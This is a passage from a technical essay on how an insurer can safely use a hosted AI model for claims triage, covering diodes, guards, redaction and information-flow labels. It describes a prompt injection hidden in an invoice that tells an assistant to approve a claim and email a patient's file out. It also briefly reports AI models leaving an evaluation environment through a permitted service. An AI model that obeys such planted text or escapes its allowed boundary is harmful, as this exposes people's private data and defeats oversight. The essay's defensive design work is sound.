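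Suppose the fastest possible receipt takes one millisecond. The malicious software accepts a message after one millisecond to signal 0 and after two to signal 1, and an accomplice on the low side reads the bits by timing the receipts. Kang and Moskowitz's formula gives about 694 bits per second for this scheme. Using more than two delays raises the rate, but never above 1,000 bits per second.

The Pump is a trusted device between the two computers, with a buffer that holds n messages. When a message arrives, the Pump stores it and sends the receipt itself. It then delivers the message to the high side and collects a separate receipt there. While the buffer has room, the low side's receipt doesn't wait for the high side. But the malicious software can refuse messages until the buffer is full. Each new message then has to wait until the software accepts an old one, so the software can again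 signal to the low side through the timing of receipts.

Kang and Moskowitz therefore added a random delay to each receipt. The Pump tracks H, the average time that the high side took to accept its last m messages. Let O be the fixed overhead of a receipt, q the probability that the buffer is full, and S the average extra wait when it is. The Pump sets the average random delay A to

A = H − O − qS,

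which makes the low side's average wait equal to H. If receipts went out faster than that, the low side would fill the buffer and reopen the channel. If they went out more slowly, both computers would sit idle. Because the Pump only matches the high side's natural speed, honest users lose almost nothing.

The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. Kang and Moskowitz rejected a uniform distribution because it has a maximum delay, and any receipt that came later than that would be an unmistakable signal.

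To send a clear bit through the Pump, the malicious software has to shift the average, which takes about m messages. With m roughly equal to n, Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case leak at 1/n of the original rate. They reached this bound by considering three attack strategies, and relied partly on judgement for one of them because a full analysis was too complicated. In the example, a buffer of 100 messages cuts the leak from 1,000 bits per second to 10, so leaking the 60,000 bits in the insurer's daily claims would take 100 minutes instead of one. The laboratory later built the device, and in a subsequent history Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck mention difficulties with manufacturing and certification.

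The insurer could use a Pump to receive the model's decisions reliably. It could not use one to send the claims, which travel from the more sensitive side to the less sensitive one. Kang and Moskowitz exclude that direction because it "grossly violates" the Bell-LaPadula rules.

### Two opposed diodes form a two-way link

A call to a hosted model needs data to flow in both directions, because the insurer must send claims to the vendor and receive triage decisions back. A single diode would block either the claims or the decisions, depending on which way it pointed. If the insurer installs one diode in each direction, information flows both out and in, as it would over a single cable.

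The same point follows from noninterference. An incoming diode guarantees that nothing on the insurer's side affects what the vendor sees through it, and an outgoing diode guarantees that nothing the vendor does affects the insurer's systems through it. But in a useful call, what the vendor sees must depend on the claim, and the insurer's actions must depend on the answer. Better hardware cannot remove these dependencies, because the service the insurer is buying requires them.

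An attacker can use the loop to extract data. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2019) lists a threat in which someone on the less trusted side sends in malware that leaks data through the return path. With a hosted agent, text may be enough without malware. The attacker tampers with a reply so that it tells the agent to read the table of bank accounts, and the agent puts the table in its next message. Both diodes work as designed while the instruction enters through one and the table leaves through the other.

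Security agencies nevertheless recommend a pair of diodes, one for each direction, for links that have to carry traffic both ways. The Australian guide describes this arrangement, with separate filters for each diode, as a common form of cross-domain solution, which is a complete installation that joins domains of different trust. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, requires a diode and physically separate equipment for each direction on links between the country's classified networks and less classified ones. It adds that such gateways generally handle only highly structured messages.

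The pair of diodes does improve on one cable with a firewall, because each direction gets a filter suited to its own danger. The outgoing filter can check for personal data and the incoming filter for malicious content. The insurer's outgoing filter would pass only the 4,096 permitted combinations of codes, and its incoming filter only the four decisions.

The position of each filter also matters. If the outgoing filter sits on the insurer's side of its diode, nobody at the vendor can reach it through that path. If the incoming filter sits on the vendor's side of the other diode, an attacker who takes it over can send bad messages in but can't use it to read anything from the insurer's network. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025) similarly argues that separate paths make it much harder to attack and extract data by the same route. It also advises agencies to monitor traffic volume, since a sudden change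 may indicate an attack.

The protocol break removes attacks that depend on malformed network packets, because the proxies discard the original packets and pass on only their contents. The break also means the insurer needs a relay outside the diodes to hold the access key and the ordinary encrypted connection that the vendor's API requires. The relay is an attractive target because it reads every prompt and answer and is exposed to the internet.

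The diodes don't protect the codes after they reach the vendor, and they don't stop data hidden in a permitted message. According to the Australian guide, a cross-domain solution can only reduce how much hidden data gets through in complex data types. For the insurer, this is more of a concern with the free-text reason than with the four-way decision.

The closest existing practice may be one in an example from Waterfall Security, where a military command centre orders civilian transport. A copy of the carriers' shipment data comes in through one gateway. Orders go out through another as small text files, after a filter has checked their format and a person has read each one. Reading every order may be manageable at hundreds a day, but at ten seconds each, the insurer's 5,000 claims would take a person almost 14 hours.

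Official advice has begun to directly address calls to outside services. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), starts from the data flows that an organisation needs and warns against treating cross-domain architecture as a single appliance between two networks. Those flows include API requests to services hosted elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

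### Bringing the model to the data

The insurer can restore true one-way flow by importing the model. The weights come in through a diode, the model runs where the claims are kept, and no prompt goes to the vendor. The transfer is practical even with cheap equipment. At the speed of pydiode's repeated transfers, 800 gigabytes of weights would take a little over four hours.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events left by an AI agent that had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried leading models behind commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines.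 They used it to rebuild the timeline and list the stolen credentials in hours, when they would have expected the work to take days.

Hugging Face describes secrecy as a second benefit, since no attacker data or credentials from the log left its environment. That can only apply to the work with GLM-5.2, because a provider's filter has to receive a request before it can block it, so the attack commands in the blocked requests had already left. The disclosure doesn't mention a diode. The episode is good evidence that an organisation can do demanding work on a model it runs itself, but the secrecy depended on ordinary network controls in an environment that an intruder had just been inside.

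OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, a commentary from a non-profit that develops privacy technology, attributes the refusal to the provider's inability to tell a victim from an attacker, even though the hosted models may well have been able to read the log. An organisation that runs its own model doesn't have to prove to anyone that it isn't an attacker. But OpenMined notes that it also gives up a provider that monitors for abuse, fixes dangerous behaviour and can be held to account.

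Using an open model usually means giving up some ability as well, because vendors keep the weights of their strongest models private. Hugging Face's staff tried the hosted models first, but their experience doesn't measure the gap because those models never did the job. The insurer can measure it for triage by running both kinds of model on past claims. If a hosted model made the right decision on 96% of them and an open model on 94%, the difference would be 100 claims a day.

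This comparison probably favours the hosted model too much if both models see only the three codes. A model on the insurer's own machines can read the whole file, including the diagnosis, because nothing in it goes to the vendor. A weaker model with the full record might make better decisions than a stronger one with 12 bits. The weaker model's disadvantage is harder to offset in work that depends more on skill than on private facts, such as a long programming task. Using a local model doesn't help an outside tester, who has to test the vendor's product.

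Imported weights also pass through the diode in the permitted direction. Loading a downloaded file can run code hidden in it, which is how a malicious dataset began the intrusion at Hugging Face. Checking a hash confirms that the file is the one the developer published, but it doesn't detect habits the model picked up in training. A model with a hidden flaw behind an incoming diode could approve the wrong claims, but it could not send the diagnoses back through the diode. The insurer's payments and letters still leave by other routes, which the diode does not cover.

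### Sending data out and keeping the answer out

A plant can use a hosted model without letting the model's output into its control network. Sensor readings leave through a diode, the vendor's model predicts which pump will fail, and an engineer reads the prediction on a separate computer. If the engineer agrees, a technician replaces the pump. The vendor still sees all the readings.

The engineer is now the return path, so a convincing false prediction could still lead the plant to shut down a healthy pump. But the engineer is slow and can check the pump first. According to Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, British and American guidance from 2026 still favours hardware-enforced boundaries for industrial networks, though the company has an obvious interest in that reading.

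The insurer could use the same arrangement for a monthly report on fraud patterns, but the arrangement would be of little use for triage because staff would have to copy 5,000 decisions a day by hand.

### Waiting a day for the answer

Delayed batches suit triage better. The insurer collects the day's claims, sends them at midnight in one file and receives the decisions the next morning. Information still flows both ways, but the exchange is reduced to one round a day, so an attacker at the vendor can react to what it has seen only once a day. If the file always leaves at the same time and is padded with dummy claims to the same length, the vendor also learns nothing from when each claim arrived or how many there were.

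For further protection, the insurer can connect the two diodes to separate machines on its own side. One machine builds the batches and sends them through the outgoing diode. The other receives the decisions through the incoming diode, matches them to the claimants and prepares the payments. If no path leads from the second machine back to the first, a malicious reply can corrupt decisions but cannot influence any later batch. The hardware then enforces the rule that the outcome of a reply must never affect a later message. The vendor still gets the three codes, and someone has to make sure that no technician connects the two machines with a cable.

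Triage allows this separation because each claim needs only one question and one answer. Adding the claims-history lookup breaks it, because the model's output contains the lookup request and its next input must contain the result. An agent relies on such exchanges throughout a task, so at one batch a day, a task of 40 turns would take 40 days.

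## Guards: checking every message that crosses

An agent's messages have to cross the boundary in both directions within seconds, and a diode doesn't check their content. For such traffic, military networks use a guard, a device between two security domains that passes a message only after checking its content against a policy.

The insurer's guard is stricter than a firewall or data-loss-prevention software. Suppose someone at the vendor has put malicious code on one of the insurer's servers, and the code sends a table of diagnoses to the vendor's API. A firewall controls which connections to allow, and the vendor's address is on its list, so the table goes through. Data-loss-prevention software checks the content and blocks whatever matches a list of prohibited words or patterns. It would stop "leukaemia" if the word were on the list, but it would probably pass the same word spelled backwards.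 The guard passes only the 4,096 combinations of three codes on its list and discards everything else, including any spelling of a diagnosis.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide similarly distinguishes an ordinary network gateway, which controls connections, from a cross-domain solution, which controls individual transactions and blocks all traffic by default. A guard also has to keep working under attack, so its designers keep the part that must be correct as small as they can.

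A product's name doesn't reliably show how it checks messages or how it is built. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's brochure, describes "guards" that search for prohibited content. *Cross Domain Solution FAQ*, from its competitor Owl Cyber Defense, says that some "high assurance guards" are only software and may not meet current US requirements.

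### From human reviewers to rules

The first guards date from the late 1970s. The ACCAT Guard, named after a US military testbed for command and control, was a computer that let email out of a classified system only after a person had reviewed it. The reviewer could recognise a secret in almost any phrasing, but could check messages only as fast as they could read them.

Later mail guards automated the checks that take little judgement, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list and whether the attachment is a permitted type. Radiant Mercury, a US government guard, uses rules to release formatted messages. In a ship's position report, for example, every field has a known place and meaning, so each field can have its own rule. The rules might pass the type of ship, round the coordinates and delete the sensor's name. Nobody has to read the result, because the rules already specify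 what to do with every message in that format.

A hosted model can reply in a fixed format too, so the insurer can use the same method.

### How guards fail, and the rules against it

Three governments' guidance covers most of the design rules. In the United States, an office of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets requirements under a strategy called Raise the Bar. The strategy applies to all cross-domain solutions that protect the government's classified information and all those sold for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Green Hills Software, which sells an operating system for such equipment, says the first version dates from 2018 and that a White House memorandum of January 2022 made agencies report their progress and any funding obstacles. Australia has its *Fundamentals* guide. Britain's NCSC had 13 principles, which UKAuthority describes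 as protections against different types of attack. The Everfox brochure is meant to sell equipment, but it usefully shows how a real device applies each principle.

A guard can check only the messages that pass through it. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* lists "always-invoked" and "non-bypassable" among its design principles. The insurer's most likely bypass is a developer's laptop with its own key to the vendor's API, but crash reports and software updates can also go around the guard. The insurer can close most of these routes by keeping the only key on the relay beyond the guard and cutting every other machine off from the internet.

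Attackers may also be able to bypass a guard through management connections. The UK principles forbid a less trusted component from managing a more trusted one. The Australian guide also warns about attacks on supporting systems, including timekeeping. For example, a guard that enforces a daily payment limit relies on a clock to determine when the day ends. An attacker who can move that clock forward gets a new day's allowance whenever the old one runs out.

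The guidance also calls for a protocol break and separate import and export paths, for the same reasons as with a pair of diodes. According to Owl Cyber Defense, Raise the Bar requires a hardware-enforced one-way transfer for all data going to or from a high-threat network such as the internet. The UK principles add that the guard should match replies to requests. The insurer's guard can then discard a decision on a claim the insurer never sent, or a second decision on the same claim.

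The checking software may itself be the weak point. A program has to interpret a PDF to check it, and the format is complicated enough that a crafted file may be able to take over the program. The UK principles therefore put conversion before verification. In Everfox's appliance, software on the sending side extracts the document's information into a simple data structure. A separate device checks that structure in hardware logic, and software on the receiving side builds a new document from it. A crafted PDF might still take over the first computer, but the attacker would then have to get something harmful past a checker that accepts only well-formed simple structures. Embedded documents go through the same process, and the software drops anything it cannot take apart.

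Everfox points out that this software doesn't try to detect malicious content. It never lets the original file cross, so it can stop attacks nobody has seen before. GCSB (2025) rates conversion as more secure than sanitisation, which removes the dangerous parts of a file and leaves the rest unchanged.

GCSB also notes that some formats, such as XML, gain nothing from conversion. Models usually return structured replies in JSON, another simple text format, but rewriting them is still worthwhile. Suppose a reply contains the field "decision" twice, first with the value "refer" and then with "approve". Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last, so the guard might check "refer" while the payment software acts on "approve". If the guard writes a new message with the value it checked and discards the original, the payment software receives only that value.

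A second filter helps to the extent that it catches bad messages the first one misses. If each of two filters misses 2% of bad messages, and their failures are independent, only 0.04% get past both. Two filters built on the same parsing library may miss exactly the same messages, in which case the second adds nothing, and an attacker will look for messages that both miss.

A guard should stop traffic if any part of it fails, because otherwise an attacker could crash the checker and send data through unchecked. Everfox's appliance shuts itself down if someone alters its key components. It can also start a fresh process for every item, so that one malicious file cannot affect how the device handles the next. Stopping on failure does let an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service halt triage by crashing the guard, so the insurer needs enough staff to handle urgent claims by hand.

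### What the NCSC changed in 2026

In May 2026 the NCSC published six new design principles. It no longer recommends the 13 older ones for any new end-to-end architecture, according to *Cyber security* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Digital Watch adds that the NCSC will keep the older principles in its assurance scheme for the medium term and is phasing out its standard designs for importing and exporting data.

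An assessor would have used the old principles to measure an installation against a list of attacks. The new guidance starts from the organisation's data flows and treats the controls along each flow as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves.

The insurer now has to follow the whole flow, from the claim record through the message builder and the guard to the vendor, and back through another check to the payment system. Under the old approach, it might have just bought a good guard and put it in front of the vendor's API. The insurer cannot build any confidence in what happens on the vendor's machines, so it has to treat the reply as untrusted, however carefully it checked the prompt.

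The NCSC intends the guidance for organisations that expect targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from a successful one. An insurer with health records could well be among them. The older rules are still good engineering for such an organisation, because guards can still fail in all the ways those rules address.

The NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have also issued joint advice on AI agents. As Osborne Clarke summarises it, organisations should start with discrete, low-risk tasks, give agents as little access as possible and use temporary credentials.

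### The insurer's outgoing guard

The guard sits between the message builder and the relay that holds the vendor's key. It checks each field separately.

| Field | What the guard sends |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tool description | One fixed text, which the guard inserts itself |
| Claim type | One of 32 codes |
| Amount band | One of 16 codes |
| Region | One of 8 codes |
| Past claims, if the model asks | 0, 1, 2, or "3 or more" |
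| Reference | A random number that the guard generates |
| Any other field | Nothing |

The guard inserts the instructions itself so a compromised message builder cannot hide data in their wording. It also keeps the table that links each random reference to a claim, so the insurer's own claim numbers never reach the vendor.

This guard is simple enough that a tester can run every valid message through it in minutes. There are 4,096 valid combinations of codes, or 16,384 with the claims count. The tester can only try a sample of the invalid messages, but the rule for those is short. The guard stops any message with a value that is not on the list.

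A claim that passes the guard is not necessarily anonymous, and the claims count makes claims easier to single out. If the model requested the count every time and claims were spread evenly, the share of claims with a unique combination would rise from about 30% to about 74%. The guard can enforce the insurer's rule against sending rare combinations only if it sees the whole day's claims.

The guard also cannot tell whether the codes are true. Malicious software in the message builder could choose the claim type and region to encode a diagnosis, and every message would still be valid. The guard limits this covert channel only by limiting how many different messages are possible.

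### The incoming guard

Suppose the four decisions are to approve a claim, request documents, refer the claim to an assessor, or refer it to the fraud team. The model returns one of them with the reference number. The guard looks up the claim and applies these rules:

| Decision | What the model may specify | Limits that the guard checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Nothing | Claim is $500 or less; the day's approvals stay within $300,000 |
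| Request documents | One of 12 document types; a deadline of 14 to 60 days | Two requests per claim |
| Refer to an assessor | Nothing | None |
| Refer to the fraud team | Nothing | 250 claims a day |

If a reply breaks a rule, the claim goes to an assessor. The list of decisions is an allow-list, so a request to change a bank account fails because no such action is on it. The document type and the deadline are typed arguments, so the guard accepts only a listed document type and a whole number in the permitted range for the deadline. The Aerospace Corporation lists a similar security control, which uses data type identifiers to validate data that crosses between security domains.

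The insurer already knows the amount and the payee, so the model's "approve" message includes neither. Letting the model name an amount would add a risk, even if the guard refused any figure above the sum claimed. If the guard reported each refusal, the model could work out the exact sum, though the insurer meant to reveal only the amount band. The model could propose $250, then $125 if that was refused or $375 if it was accepted, and keep halving the range. Nine proposals would be enough to find any whole-dollar claim up to $500.

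An error message to the model is an outgoing message and needs the same protection as a prompt. The safest response to any decision from the model is a plain "received", whether or not the guard carried out the decision. This makes the model less useful, because it cannot correct mistakes that the guard doesn't report. Detailed errors are safe if they depend only on the model's reply, such as "the deadline must be between 14 and 60 days".

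Leaving aside the reference, there are 567 valid replies, and 564 of them are document requests. A tester can try all 567 and then test the daily limits separately.

### What the guard guarantees

Let s be the guard's current state, which covers the open claims, the day's totals and the requests already made. Let P(s) be the set of actions that the policy permits in that state. When a reply a arrives, the guard chooses an action G(s, a), and its designers have to make sure that

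G(s, a) ∈ P(s) for every possible reply a.

This is always achievable because the guard can fall back on a referral to an assessor, which is always permitted. After each action the guard updates its state, and the same condition applies to the next reply. So no sequence of replies, however long, can produce an action outside the policy.

The argument assumes nothing about the model. It holds even if the model misunderstands the task, someone has planted instructions in a document, the vendor has substituted a cheaper model, or a vendor employee types the replies by hand. The insurer has no such guarantee that the codes it sends will stay secret, because that depends on what the vendor does with them.

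The guarantee depends on the insurer's own systems. The guard must be correct and impossible to bypass, and each permitted action must do only what the people who wrote the policy think it does. In July 2026, OpenAI models left an evaluation environment through a flawed package service that they had permission to use, which shows that any permitted service is part of the boundary. Here, that includes the insurer's payment system and the program that prints letters requesting documents.

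With these limits, the model can wrongly approve at most $300,000 a day, or 600 claims of $500 each. The money goes to accounts already on file, so a thief would have to submit false claims first. A daily limit restricts only how fast losses grow, so they could reach $3 million if nobody notices for ten days.

### Permitted actions can still be wrong

The guard checks whether each decision is permitted, not whether it is a good one. A model could refer 250 honest islanders to the fraud team every day and stay within the policy, because each referral is a permitted decision on an open claim. It could also ask every cancer patient for a document they have already sent. Sending every claim to an assessor is permitted too, even though 5,000 referrals would overwhelm the assessors and delay the urgent claims.

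Tighter limits help up to a point. The insurer could cap fraud referrals by region, or hold the day's decisions for review if approvals rise well above their usual rate. But if a rule could always tell right decisions from wrong ones, the insurer could use it for triage and wouldn't need the model.

Staff can also recheck a random sample of decisions. If 5% of decisions are wrong and staff recheck 100 a day, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one error on the first day. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling will therefore probably catch a model that has become generally worse, but it can easily miss one that approves a few false claims for an accomplice.

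An insurer that vouches for the system can guarantee that no reply will cause a payment above $500, but not that every payment will be deserved. For that it has only evidence from past claims and samples like these, which may stop applying if the vendor changes the model.

### Why free text is the hard case

In the second version of the insurer's system, the model adds a reason of up to 200 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible reasons of that length, so nobody can list the acceptable ones, and most of the techniques that make a guard reliable stop working.

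Conversion, for instance, removes dangers that lie in a file's format. Plain text has hardly any format, and conversion leaves its words unchanged. A reason might falsely tell the assessor that the claimant has already passed an identity check. It might also contain instructions for another model that reads it. The guard can confirm that the message is 200 tokens of ordinary English, but that check doesn't catch either problem.

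Outgoing text poses a similar problem because it can reveal a secret without stating it. "She has lost her hair since the treatment began" names no disease, but most readers would guess cancer. To catch the disclosure, a guard would need to interpret the sentence about as well as those readers do.

Agents with a command shell have the same problem. The shell's only argument is a string of text, so checking the argument's type rules out almost nothing. The insurer can replace the shell with a few narrow tools or rely on the sandbox around it to limit what the commands can reach.

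Free text is easy to guard if someone has written it in advance. The outside tester's guard can hold a hash of each of the 500 secret questions and pass only exact matches. The vendor still gets to read the questions, but a software fault cannot send it the answer key. If the questions are multiple-choice, the incoming guard can accept a single letter for each answer and discard the rest. Text that a person or model composes on the spot is hard to guard.

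### How much redaction tools miss

The insurer might want to send the claimant's own description of what happened, with the personal details masked. In 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that masks personal details in text. It is small enough to run on the insurer's machines, so the unmasked text never has to leave them. It can process up to 128,000 tokens at once and masks eight categories of detail, such as names, dates and account numbers.

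OpenAI tested the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a public benchmark. The filter found 98.04% of the personal details (recall), and 94.04% of what it masked was personal information (precision). After OpenAI corrected mistakes in the benchmark's labels, recall was 98.08% and precision was 96.79%.

Those are good scores, but the insurer handles many claims. If each day's 5,000 descriptions contained four personal details apiece, and the filter missed details at the benchmark's corrected rate, it would let 384 through each day. If those were spread at random, they would affect about 370 claimants. The filter would also mask about 650 pieces of text it should have left alone, and some might matter to the decision.

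The insurer's real error rate could be much worse. OpenAI also tested the filter on a specialised type of text, where its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 54% before a small amount of further training raised it to 96%. Claim descriptions are full of policy jargon and half-finished sentences, so the insurer should test the filter on its own text before relying on any published figure. OpenAI notes that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and advises human review in medical and financial work. People with unusual names, who are the easiest to trace, may therefore be less well protected.

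For this insurer, the choice of categories may matter more than the error rate. None of the eight categories covers diagnoses, so the filter could score 100% and still pass "third round of chemotherapy", which would break the policy that no diagnosis reaches the vendor. The insurer could train the filter to mask medical terms, but would then have to measure the error rate again.

All these figures concern details that people include in ordinary writing. Someone smuggling data out can avoid anything that looks like a name or a number, for example by encoding an account number in the lengths of the sentences. The Australian guide warns that filtering for prohibited words will not, by itself, stop deliberate leaks. The same is surely true of a more advanced filter that still passes whatever it doesn't recognise.

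Redaction is worth having as an extra layer. Cutting the number of personal details exposed each day from 20,000 to 384 is a large improvement for claimants. But an insurer that has promised to send no personal details would still break that promise hundreds of times a day.

### Fixed answers and human release

The insurer often doesn't need free text. It could write 60 standard reasons, such as "the amount is unusual for this type of claim", and have the model return the number of the one that fits. The guard checks that the number is between 1 and 60, and the insurer's software prints the matching sentence. The model can still pick a wrong reason, but it cannot use this fixed schema to send an instruction to another model or an invented identity check. The same approach works for outgoing text if claimants describe the event by choosing options on a form.

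Some claims will not fit any of the 60 reasons. The insurer can estimate how many by having staff apply the list to past claims. If 8% don't fit, 400 claims a day need either a person's decision or a free-text reason that a person reads before anyone else acts on it.

The ACCAT Guard uses human release of this kind, and the staff time required depends on how much there is to read. A 200-token reason is about 150 words and takes roughly 38 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Reading all 5,000 reasons would take 52 hours a day, or about seven full-time staff. Reading 400 would take a little over four hours. A reviewer who almost never finds a problem will probably start to skim, so the smaller set should also get closer attention.

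The reviewer has to see everything in the message. Everfox notes that files can hold information in places that both human reviewers and data-loss-prevention software will miss. Text can contain invisible characters too, so the guard should reduce it to ordinary visible characters before the review.

The UK principles also require the guard to tie the approval to the data that was approved. Otherwise a compromised program could show the reviewer a harmless description and then send a different one. For email, Everfox's guards can check a digital signature on the message before releasing it. The insurer's reviewer could likewise sign each description on a separate machine. The guard would then reject the text if even one character changed after signing.

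## Security labels for what an agent reads and sends

A guard judges a message by its content, which doesn't always show where the information came from. A remark about hair loss might come from a public leaflet or a patient's file, and a request to approve a claim might come from the insurer or a stranger's PDF. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, concludes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone".

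Multilevel security, an older approach to this problem, lets one system handle data of several classifications without exposing any of it to people or programs not cleared for it. Every piece of data has a label that determines where it may go.

### No read up, no write down

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model, which underlies the use of diodes on secret networks, has two rules. Suppose the insurer assigns level 0 to public policy terms, level 1 to the three codes, and level 2 to names, diagnoses and bank accounts. Let L(o) be the level of a file o, C(s) the clearance of a program s, and L(s) the level at which s is currently working.

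- No read up: s may read o only if L(o) ≤ C(s).
- No write down: s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

The ban on writing down exists because of malicious software. A cleared clerk may be trustworthy, but a program the clerk runs could copy a diagnosis into a public file.

Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect data from corruption. A subject s may read an object o only if I(o) ≥ I(s), and may write to o only if I(o) ≤ I(s), where I is the integrity level. For example, a payment program may not take figures from an anonymous email, and the sender of that email may not write to the payment ledger. Under this strict version, a trusted agent could never open a claimant's attachment. A milder version, which agent systems generally follow, lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read.

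Dorothy Denning's lattice model of 1976 covers labels that don't fit on a single scale. It specifies which labels may flow to which others, and gives any two labels a join, the least restrictive label that respects both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts: the set R of people who may read the data, and a mark t for trusted or untrusted. Data derived from two sources gets the label

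(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, the less trusted of t₁ and t₂).

An agent may send the result to a group of recipients only if all of them are in the combined set of readers. The insurer's labels might look like this:

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | Anyone | Yes |
| The three codes for Ana's claim | Staff, vendor, Ana | Yes |
| Ana's diagnosis | Staff, Ana | Yes |
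| Ana's attachment | Staff, Ana | No |
| Ben's attachment | Staff, Ben | No |

### Why the label soon blocks everything

Suppose the insurer runs an agent on its own machines, with no vendor involved. The agent's context is all the text the model receives as input. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a reply, so the reply's label is the join of the labels on everything in the context.

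At first the context holds only the instructions and tool descriptions, which anyone may read. Once the agent opens Ana's attachment, only staff and Ana may read the context. Once it opens Ben's, only staff may. From then on the agent cannot write to either claimant, even to tell Ana something from her own file. The context is also untrusted, so a rule that allows payments only from a trusted context blocks every approval.

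*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that further reads cannot restore a permission the context has lost. With |U| possible readers and |T| levels of trust, the context's label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times. Starting a new conversation for each claim keeps Ana's data separate from Ben's, but each conversation still becomes untrusted when the agent reads the first attachment.

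Practical systems therefore let a trusted party relax a label. Declassification allows more people to read something, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. The insurer's code declassifies an amount when it replaces $437 with a band, and an assessor endorses an invoice by checking it. Any program that can do either becomes part of the trusted computing base. The decision to release data must also come from a trusted context so that an attacker can't choose what gets released, a requirement called robust declassification.

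### The vendor as a reader

A prompt to a hosted model is a message to the vendor. The vendor has a clearance of 1, and the prompt takes the highest level of anything in it, so one diagnosis raises the whole prompt to level 2 and the insurer's code must refuse to send it. The highest level can understate the risk, because fields that are harmless alone may identify someone when combined, as the codes for a dialysis claim from the islands did.

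Research on agents usually leaves out label checks on what the agent sends to the model. Costa and colleagues assume that an adversary cannot observe these queries, so their system checks labels only before tool calls. They mention that the same code could check every action, including model queries. The insurer needs that stricter setting, with the vendor named as a recipient of each query.

Replies need a label too. Costa and colleagues describe a finer integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. For every reply from a hosted model, that list includes the vendor, however trustworthy the prompt was. If only trusted data may trigger a payment, a reply can trigger one only if the insurer trusts the vendor for payments. The guard limits that trust to $500 a claim and $300,000 a day.

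### A claim with instructions in the attachment

Suppose the insurer extends its system to check invoices. Ana claims $420 for a hospital visit and attaches a two-page invoice. Someone has added tiny white text to the second page saying that staff have already verified the claim, and that the assistant should approve it and email the patient's file to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that an agent reads while working.

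If the insurer pastes the invoice into a prompt, the vendor receives Ana's diagnosis, so the policy fails before the model acts on the prompt. The insurer also has no guarantee that the model will ignore the planted text.

With labels, the claim could go like this:

1. The insurer's code sends the hosted model the task, the three codes and the tool descriptions. The vendor may read all of them.
2. The model returns a plan. The code should read the invoice total, compare it with the amount claimed, approve the claim if they match, and otherwise refer it to an assessor.
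3. The insurer's code opens the invoice and stores the text in a variable that only staff and Ana may read, marked untrusted.
4. A small model on the insurer's own machine extracts the total. It has no tools and may return only a whole number from 0 to 500.
5. The insurer's code compares the two amounts and passes the decision to the guard.

The planted text can still affect the number. If the invoice is for $240, the text might cause the small model to return 420 instead. It cannot add an email to the plan, because the plan was complete before anyone opened the invoice. If the plan had included an email step, the label check would have blocked any recipient outside the staff except Ana.

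Approval now depends on an untrusted number, so a strict integrity rule would block it. The insurer must decide whether to endorse the number for this one comparison. Endorsing it would let a forged invoice through, but a forged invoice with no hidden text would get through as well.

Whether the amounts matched is information from Ana's invoice, so it shouldn't reach the hosted model either. If a later prompt needs to include it, the insurer has to declassify it first.

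### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

The example closely follows CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter, written in ordinary code, runs the plan, calls the tools, and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

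In most deployments, a vendor would host both models. Quarantine would then keep the invoice away from the planner and the tools, but the vendor would still read it. To prevent that, the insurer has to run the quarantined model itself, as in the example.

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL on the full set. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59.

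Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how the policy checks affect CaMeL by running it with and without them on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without the checks and 18 with them. The results were similar with another model, MiMo-v2.5. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 completed attack runs without the checks and in none of the 588 with them.

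Most of the protection on this benchmark came from writing the plan first. About two-thirds of the banking attacks need a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain. The checks stopped the last 1% of attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. An insurer that only wants fewer incidents might skip them, but one that has promised to keep diagnoses confidential needs them, because an agent following a fixed plan can still send the wrong data.

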